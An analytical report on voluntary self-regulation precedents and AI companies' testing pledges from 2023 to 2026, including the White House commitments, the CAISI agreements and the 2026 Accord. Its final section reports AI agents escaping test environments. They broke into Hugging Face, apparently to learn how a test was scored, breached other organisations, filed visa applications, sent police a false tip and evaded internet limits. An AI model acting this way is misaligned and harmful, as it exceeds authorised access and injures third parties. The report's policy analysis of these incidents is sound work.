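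In autumn 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI then made the same promise, which looks like copying. But the White House Accord soon called for similar steps across the industry, so political pressure could explain some of this behaviour. Mowshowitz reports that the developers have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. One would expect this shortfall if job candidates and journalists can see the promise but not how much access the evaluators get.

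Hiring records from several companies would be stronger evidence, but nobody has published them. If a developer adopted a costly practice and then began winning candidates from its rivals, and the rivals copied the practice when no government was asking for it, the race to the top would be the best explanation.

Even if other companies do copy a leading company's safety practices, the world might not be safer overall. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it is a bad tradeoff, because he considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate and thinks its example encourages others to build powerful systems faster.

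Competition for idealistic staff could also give companies a reason to prefer bad laws. In a theoretical model by the economists de Bettignies and Robinson, employees value the chance to correct a social ill, and their employer captures part of that value. In some settings, the employer then profits by lobbying for inefficient rules, because its good conduct stands out against them. The model doesn't show that any AI company does this, and Amodei argues publicly for federal legislation. But it does imply that recruiting on safety is not evidence of supporting good regulation, or vice versa.

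### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies had good reason to want a better reputation in the late 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered for other companies' mistakes. Nash found that trade associations imposed industry codes where citizens and government thought the industry lacked self-control or was inherently unsafe.

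In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but set no pollution targets. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could arguably have complied by using less paper in its offices.

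Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their study.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members to test whether the programme worked. They used data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how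 far its emissions were above or below that figure.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In the simpler of the two statistical models, they improved more slowly. In the stricter model, which accounts for fixed differences between companies, membership had no significant effect on the rate of improvement, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that it had made companies worse.

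The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement across the industry sped up after 1990, but the trade association's members kept to roughly their earlier pace while other companies accelerated. If the association had looked only at its own members before and after 1989, it could easily have claimed a success. Lenox later attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

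Companies chose whether to join, and if those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking at local pressure on a company's other plants. Pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push the whole company into Responsible Care, but it should not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. Membership that results from pressure elsewhere in the company therefore allows a fairer test. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they too found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Their method assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, which is debatable, but the two studies reached much the same answer with different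 designs.

The programme also did not prevent further regulation. Quality Digest, a trade publication, reports that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did in 2002. By then, American law had come to require most of what the industry had promised. The programme may still have slowed regulation.

In 2002 the association overhauled the programme, and from 2005 it required outside certification, as critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and finds no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents, but accidents are rare,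 so the study could have missed a modest benefit. A likely reason for the emissions result is that the new programme centred on management systems, and a company can pass an audit of its system without polluting less.

### The European carmakers' agreement

Unlike Responsible Care, the European carmakers' promise included a numerical target. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a quarter below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. The European Commission welcomed the "clearly quantified" objective, and governments collected the data needed to check whether it was met.

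The target was also weaker than the one politicians had wanted. Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a campaign group's briefing, notes that EU leaders and the European Parliament had approved an objective of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. CORDIS's *Curb pollution from cars says Commission* records that the carmakers were to reach their target collectively. This created a free-rider problem, because a company could keep selling cars that used a lot of fuel and hope that others would bring the average down.

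By 2008 the European manufacturers' average was 152.3 grams, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). They had made nearly three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers came much closer to the target, averaging 142.6 and 141.8 grams in 2009.

Between 2000 and 2006, the average CO2 emissions of new cars in Europe fell by about 1.6 grams per kilometre a year. In February 2007 the European Commission announced that it would propose a binding law, and between 2006 and 2009 the average fell by almost 5 grams a year. Carmakers began launching fuel-saving models partly in reaction to the coming regulation, according to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009). The report also mentions record oil prices and new car taxes linked to emissions, and the Commission adds the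 recession and government schemes for scrapping old cars. The threat of a law probably accelerated the improvement, but nobody can say by how much.

In April 2009 the EU replaced carmakers' voluntary promise with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). It set a fleet average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay a premium that grew with the size of the miss, so it could no longer rely on the industry average. Manufacturers could still form a pool to meet their targets jointly, but they had to agree to it openly.

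Transport & Environment says the recognition that the promise had failed inspired the law. The companies may still have gained from the promise, even though they broke it, if the agreement held off an earlier law. They faced no penalty until 2012, fourteen years after the agreement. Nobody knows whether Europe would have legislated in 1998 without the promise, so the public may have lost nothing from the delay.

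### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at one another's plants. A serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each utility had a stake in the safety of even the worst-run plants.

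Unlike Responsible Care, INPO assessed the plants itself instead of relying on their owners' word. If an owner ignored it, INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Although INPO made only two referrals, a utility that knew a referral could close its reactor had a strong reason to fix problems while they were still private.

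The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed study that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, who rely on his account, add that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper competitor.

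The evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that in concentrated industries, almost all companies tend to join a scheme at the same time, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout. Researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, the NRC or the fear caused by Three Mile Island.

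### Inspection, sanctions and a regulator in the background

All three industries had a motive to make promises, but they differed in whether anyone could discover a broken promise and act on it. Under the original Responsible Care, nobody outside a company had to check its progress, and a company that made no progress kept its membership. The carmakers' results were public, but no company had its own target or was penalized for missing the shared one. INPO had inspectors, backed by a federal agency that could close a plant.

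The certification studies suggest that inspection alone achieves little. King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to judge a company fairly and knowledgeable enough to understand its work. They doubted that a trade association could impose these sanctions, because its board consists of the companies it would have to punish and because competition law often limits how far rivals can penalise one another. The regulator doesn't have to run the scheme; in nuclear power, it was enough that the NRC could act on INPO's findings.

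Three cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Weak competition may have contributed as much to INPO's success as the NRC did, and a scheme backed by a powerful regulator might still fail in an industry where companies gain customers by moving faster than their competitors.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in three ways that should discourage free riding. There are few leading developers, each is large enough to have a lot at stake in the industry's reputation, and an accident at one could lead governments to regulate all of them. They should therefore find it easier to sustain a joint promise than 180 chemical companies did.

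But AI companies compete far more fiercely than the utilities did. A developer that delays a model for testing can lose customers and staff to a rival within weeks. Economists analyse this problem as a game between competing developers. Utilities could also share safety lessons without losing much business, whereas an AI company's safety findings may reveal how it trains its models.

The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can't order a model off the market. The European Commission can, so the same pledge may be backed by a regulator in the EU but not in the United States.

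AI risks are also harder to measure. Inspectors can measure a chemical release in pounds, and carmakers had a standard test that gave a result in grams, but developers and governments have no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone build a bioweapon. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because federal law already required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. AI has no comparable public record that covers companies regardless of whether they made a promise.

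Finally, the earlier schemes had years to fail and recover. The carmakers had a decade to meet their target and missed it, and the main study of Responsible Care appeared more than ten years after the programme began. A frontier model may be obsolete in a few months, so a similar study of an AI pledge would cover models that nobody uses any more. The delay matters more when a mistake is irreversible. The NRC could shut down a reactor, but no regulator can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it and people have copied them.

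## What did AI companies promise between 2023 and spring 2026?

Frontier developers made five main promises about testing between July 2023 and May 2026. The first was a general pledge to look for dangers before releasing a model, and the latest let a named government body examine unreleased models. Political pressure preceded all five, but the evidence that it caused them is uneven. In 2023 the White House openly asked companies for commitments. In August 2024 and May 2026 companies signed testing agreements while a possible law or order was in the news, but outsiders have to infer their motives from dates and anonymous sources.

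### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration began pressing AI companies in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when Pew's surveys already showed public concern rising. In May President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility for safe innovation, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September.

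Government officials said they had "secured" the commitments and called them a "bridge to government action" while preparing an executive order and seeking legislation. Companies therefore had little reason to think that signing would make the administration drop its plans. They had more reason to hope that the eventual rules would resemble what they had already accepted. None of this proves what any company was thinking.

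The first commitment is the one about testing. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of the models covered, drawing on independent experts. They agreed to give significant attention to several dangers:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software flaws
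- a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- bias and discrimination.

They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model covering its safety evaluations, except details that would be irresponsible to disclose. The other six commitments concerned sharing information about risks, protecting the files needed to run unreleased models, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

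The promise to test covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the promise covered almost every later flagship model, but if it meant the day of release, a company didn't have to test a new model that was slightly weaker than a rival's best one.

The companies also named no test result that would stop a release. Other wording in the pledge was just as loose. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told the AI publication Transformer that a reward scheme for reporting flaws "arguably complies" even if it excludes many problems with the models themselves. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that the companies were following the pledge unevenly a year after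 making it.

It isn't clear whether the promise is still in force. The companies intended it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, but they didn't specify whose regulations would count. Biden's executive order required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A company could argue that the EU's rules have replaced its 2023 promise. A critic could reply that the companies made the promise to the American government, which has no such rules.

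### The Bletchley testing statement

In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that governments should not rely on AI companies to "mark their own homework", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. He launched the body now called UK AISI at the summit.

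The testing agreement was a chair's statement summarising one session, which is weaker than a signed pledge. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. xAI and the French developer Mistral AI took part, although neither had joined the White House commitments.

Participants recognised the importance of working together to test next-generation models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that developers should assess models before and after deployment, and that governments have a role in seeing that external evaluations take place. This role for governments went further than the White House commitments, which let each company choose its own outside experts.

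The statement made only weak commitments to action. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and to share results where they could do so safely. The British institute aimed to have its evaluations ready for models due out in 2024. No company committed in the statement to handing over a particular model by a particular date. Four major developers did agree at the summit to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to provide access.

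Companies at Bletchley faced diplomatic pressure, because refusing to discuss testing with ten governments would have attracted attention. But the British announcement contained no threat of a law if companies did not cooperate. Some participants already doubted that this was enough, including Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

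### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that critics, rights activists and governments warned that fake news stories and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) could manipulate voters. Many of those who gave these warnings wanted international standards.

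In Seoul, the companies promised safety frameworks and thresholds for severe risks, mostly to address dangers other than deepfakes. Public worry about deepfakes may help explain why politicians wanted an agreement, but it doesn't explain what the companies put in it. Public accounts of the summit don't connect the promise to a particular bill either, so the main link between public pressure and the promise is timing.

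The Seoul commitments improved on Bletchley's by setting a deadline. Signatories had to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025, so anyone could check whether a company had met it.

The 16 original signatories also came from more countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East alongside the large American companies. The list later grew to 20 and included Nvidia, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Such a varied group would probably only have accepted a promise that left many decisions to each company, which may be why the Seoul commitments let each one set and apply its own thresholds.

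Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether the voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### The first American testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. These were the first American promises in which either company accepted a specific government tester.

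The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announcement also gave no minimum testing time, no definition of a major model, and no requirement that the companies act on the institute's suggestions. A company could have met those published terms by handing over a model two days before launch, too late for most testing to change anything.

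California's legislators were due to vote that same week on a bill to regulate AI broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). NIST traced the agreements to Biden's 2023 executive order and the companies' earlier commitments to the White House. Only the timing suggests that the companies signed to weaken the case for the California bill. The vote itself is very unlikely to have prompted the agreements, since access to unreleased models takes time to negotiate, but the companies may have had the bill in mind for months.

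### Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It kept the federal testing body but renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security".

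Then in spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, but withheld it from the public. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) reported that Mythos could find flaws in almost all websites, and that the EU was in touch with Anthropic about having European banks tested for weaknesses. Utility companies were also worried. By early May, according to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, so withholding Mythos could no longer keep those capabilities out of circulation.

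The US government's response was contradictory. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it, after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. In April the White House forced out the head of CAISI, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of his ties to the company. Within weeks, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the blacklisting and use Anthropic's new models.

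The White House's cyber office also met technology companies and trade groups around the end of April to discuss the security concerns Mythos had raised. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a plan under discussion there for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models before federal, state and local governments used them.

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a broader measure, an executive order that might create a government review of new models. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) described the order as possibly "requiring" oversight before release. But some officials wanted only early access to models, with no power to block them. The "mandatory review" in the headlines could therefore have meant anything from handing over a model to waiting for permission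 to release it. A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

The next day, 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as those made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Five leading American developers had now agreed to government testing before release.

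The agreements provide for joint research as well as testing before and after release. According to NIST, staff from other agencies can take part in evaluations, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across government, regularly gives feedback.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, a substantial amount of work for a small office, but NIST didn't say how many took place before release or how often a company changed a model as a result. NIST also said that developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but the announcement doesn't require them to. A company that supplied only the public version might still be keeping its agreement, though CAISI could learn much less about the model's dangerous abilities.

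NIST did not say which terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements had changed, only that the new ones reflected Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The institute's 2024 announcement was about safety risks and ways to reduce them. In the 2026 announcement, CAISI wrote mainly about national security and added that the agreements would help the government understand the state of international AI competition.

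Microsoft described its side of the arrangement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). It will work with NIST on ways to probe models for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, which it compares to checking whether airbags and brakes work. The two will also develop shared datasets and procedures so that other testers can repeat an evaluation. Much of this is research into how to test, which the field needs, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to submitting every important model.

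### A tester without a law behind it

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop points out. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the centre's allocation for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was still too little and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

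Without a statute, an administration can alter the centre's work quickly and without explanation. Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department had removed it from its website for unclear reasons, Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A Republican senator objected in a letter to two White House officials, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). By November the White House also had informal influence over the centre. The centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

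CAISI's findings are also not binding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the example of export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model involved days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The government had the power to restrict the model and was not required to consult its own testers first.

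### Did the threat of an order move the companies?

The best direct evidence is a line in Axios, based on sources at top AI companies and published on the day of the announcement. Axios reported that the companies recognised the need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". This is very close to the economists' account of forestalling regulation. But the words are Axios's own and describe cooperation with the White House's wider effort on powerful models, so they don't establish why any company signed with CAISI.

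White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on some of the plans the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Of the three new signatories, only Google is on that list. Microsoft and xAI may have heard about the plans at the cyber office's meeting with technology companies (Axios didn't name the participants), or they may have signed without knowing about them.

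The companies probably did not negotiate the agreements overnight in response to a newspaper report, or even in the week after the briefings. The administration also had a plan for testing well before Mythos. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* describes the agreements as fulfilling a July 2025 pledge to work with companies on vetting their models for national security risks. According to one of Axios's sources, the Pentagon was also already working on its testing plan before Mythos appeared.

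The companies may have had other motives too. Microsoft cited public trust and the national security expertise of government testers. It didn't mention a possible executive order, but a company trying to avoid one would be unlikely to say so. Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI, announced the same day, is better evidence. An American executive order would not oblige it to work with a British institute, so it probably had some broader interest in government testing. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon and may have welcomed better relations with another department.

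The threat of regulation was also inconsistent. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said the White House was studying a process in which models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* reported that within days the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation, and that a lobbyist complained that factions in the White House disagreed about what should happen. The order Trump signed on 2 June made participation voluntary.

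A strict rule was therefore possible in early May but far from certain. A company that wants to avoid such a rule should gain most from a modest promise at a time like that. The agreements fit that prediction, but they would look the same if CAISI had been working through its 2025 instructions and happened to finish that week. My best guess could change if we learned when the talks began, because alarm over Mythos can't have started negotiations that were already under way. For now, the evidence indicates that the threat of a strict rule gave companies an extra reason to cooperate and may have sped up the agreements, but not that it produced them.

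| Promise | Trigger, and evidence that it mattered | Testing duty | Missing element |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Direct requests from the Biden administration; documented | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases | A result that would stop a release |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | A summit of governments; documented as diplomacy, with no law threatened | Work with governments on tests before and after deployment | Named models and dates |
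| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A second summit and calls for international standards; mostly timing | Assess severe risks against the company's own thresholds | An outside check on the thresholds and results |
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | A California bill; timing only | Give a government institute access to major new models before and after release | A minimum testing time and a duty to act on findings |
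| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Alarm over Mythos and a possible review order; timing and anonymous sources | Allow government evaluation before and after release, including in classified settings | A tester with a legal basis and the power to act on its findings |

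## How did companies and governments respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. Between July and December the companies that built them paused some training, shelved a model and signed a new voluntary pledge. The US government backed the pledge and set up a task force, but created no legal duty to test. CAISI's May testing agreements offered little protection because they deal mainly with models near or after release, and most of the agents escaped while their developers were still testing or training them.

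### Agents that escaped their tests

In the best-known incident, on 11–13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

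On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and in September it reported a fourth case. In all four, Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta disclosed a testing incident in August. Another OpenAI incident involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

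More incidents came to light in October. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

These disclosures are a poor guide to which company's models behave worst. Most come from the developers themselves, and a company that searches its records more carefully will find more to report. According to Mascellino, only three of the Accord's six signatories had disclosed such incidents in the period before it. The other three may have had fewer incidents or searched less carefully.

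### Calls to slow down

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in development.

Anthropic's chief executive linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could attack targets without being told to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei, who sees models before the public does, worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as poorly aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

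Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about such behaviour from the extra time. He believes that current models offer plenty to study, and that a delay of even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff.
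- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was admitting the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him and promised to match the commitment. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that month that each company was responsible for deploying its models safely and that the industry did not need a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

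The Associated Press reported that some critics suspected Altman and Amodei of trying to impress investors before their companies' stock-market listings, or to get ahead of the midterm elections. Asking to slow down seems an odd way to attract investors, but a leading company would lose much less from a coordinated slowdown than from slowing down alone. Amodei recommended a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies' unilateral actions are therefore better evidence of how much they were willing to give up.

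### Pauses, a shelved model and a postponed training run

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause. It said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. News agencies disagreed about which actions by its models had prompted the pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

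Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. Halting the evaluations removed one source of accidents but also made it harder to learn what the models could do.

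Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, so the delay should affect everything the company later builds on that model. The delay fits Amodei's argument for a slower pace, but Anthropic says no incident caused it, so it shouldn't be counted as a response to an accident. Outsiders can't easily check the length of the delay because they never saw the original schedule.

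These decisions delayed the companies in a fast-moving market, so they are stronger evidence of concern than signing a pledge. But they could also reflect ordinary business caution, since a company facing lawsuits over its agents has good commercial reasons not to sell a model that exceeds its permissions. OpenAI also said it would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the time it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would make it easier to delay the listing. The developers could end most of these pauses whenever they judged their own safeguards good enough.

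### The four layers of the Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, and on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. The 308-word Accord consists mainly of "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to set up. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them at length.

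In the first layer, a company uses "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". The controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The last phrase closely matches the summer's accidents, which is good evidence that they influenced the text. But the layer doesn't specify what result would require a company to stop.

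The second layer requires each company to "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls are working and that problems get fixed. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The team's authority matters because OpenAI evidently already had people who could see a problem but couldn't make the company act on it.

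*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out choices that companies still have to make about such a team, including whether it examines only the model or also the surrounding system and the company's governance, and whether the company's own staff do the work. The Accord specifies an internal team but limits its task to "controls, monitoring, and detection", so the team could confirm that an alarm works without examining why managers ignored it.

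The third layer is a promise to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This doesn't require testing the model itself, so a company could keep the promise without letting anyone outside measure how much its model helps with making a biological weapon. The promise is also weaker than Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, because it doesn't guarantee the outsider continuing access.

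The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the auditors and the people who run the controls, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Directors can put pressure on managers in a way that a junior safety team cannot, so this may prove to be the most useful layer if the directors understand the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu describes Sacks as treating the Accord as if it had already achieved its goal.

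### The White House task force

No body existed to follow up on the Accord until October, when Trump created a task force he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers while the task force is working with those same companies.

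Gold reported on 13 October that the visa application incident had prompted the task force's first "action". The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. After Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House likewise said that notifying the government and fixing the problem was "not optional". Within two weeks of the Accord's signing, officials were thus demanding something the companies had not promised, since none of the Accord's four layers includes a duty to report accidents to the government.

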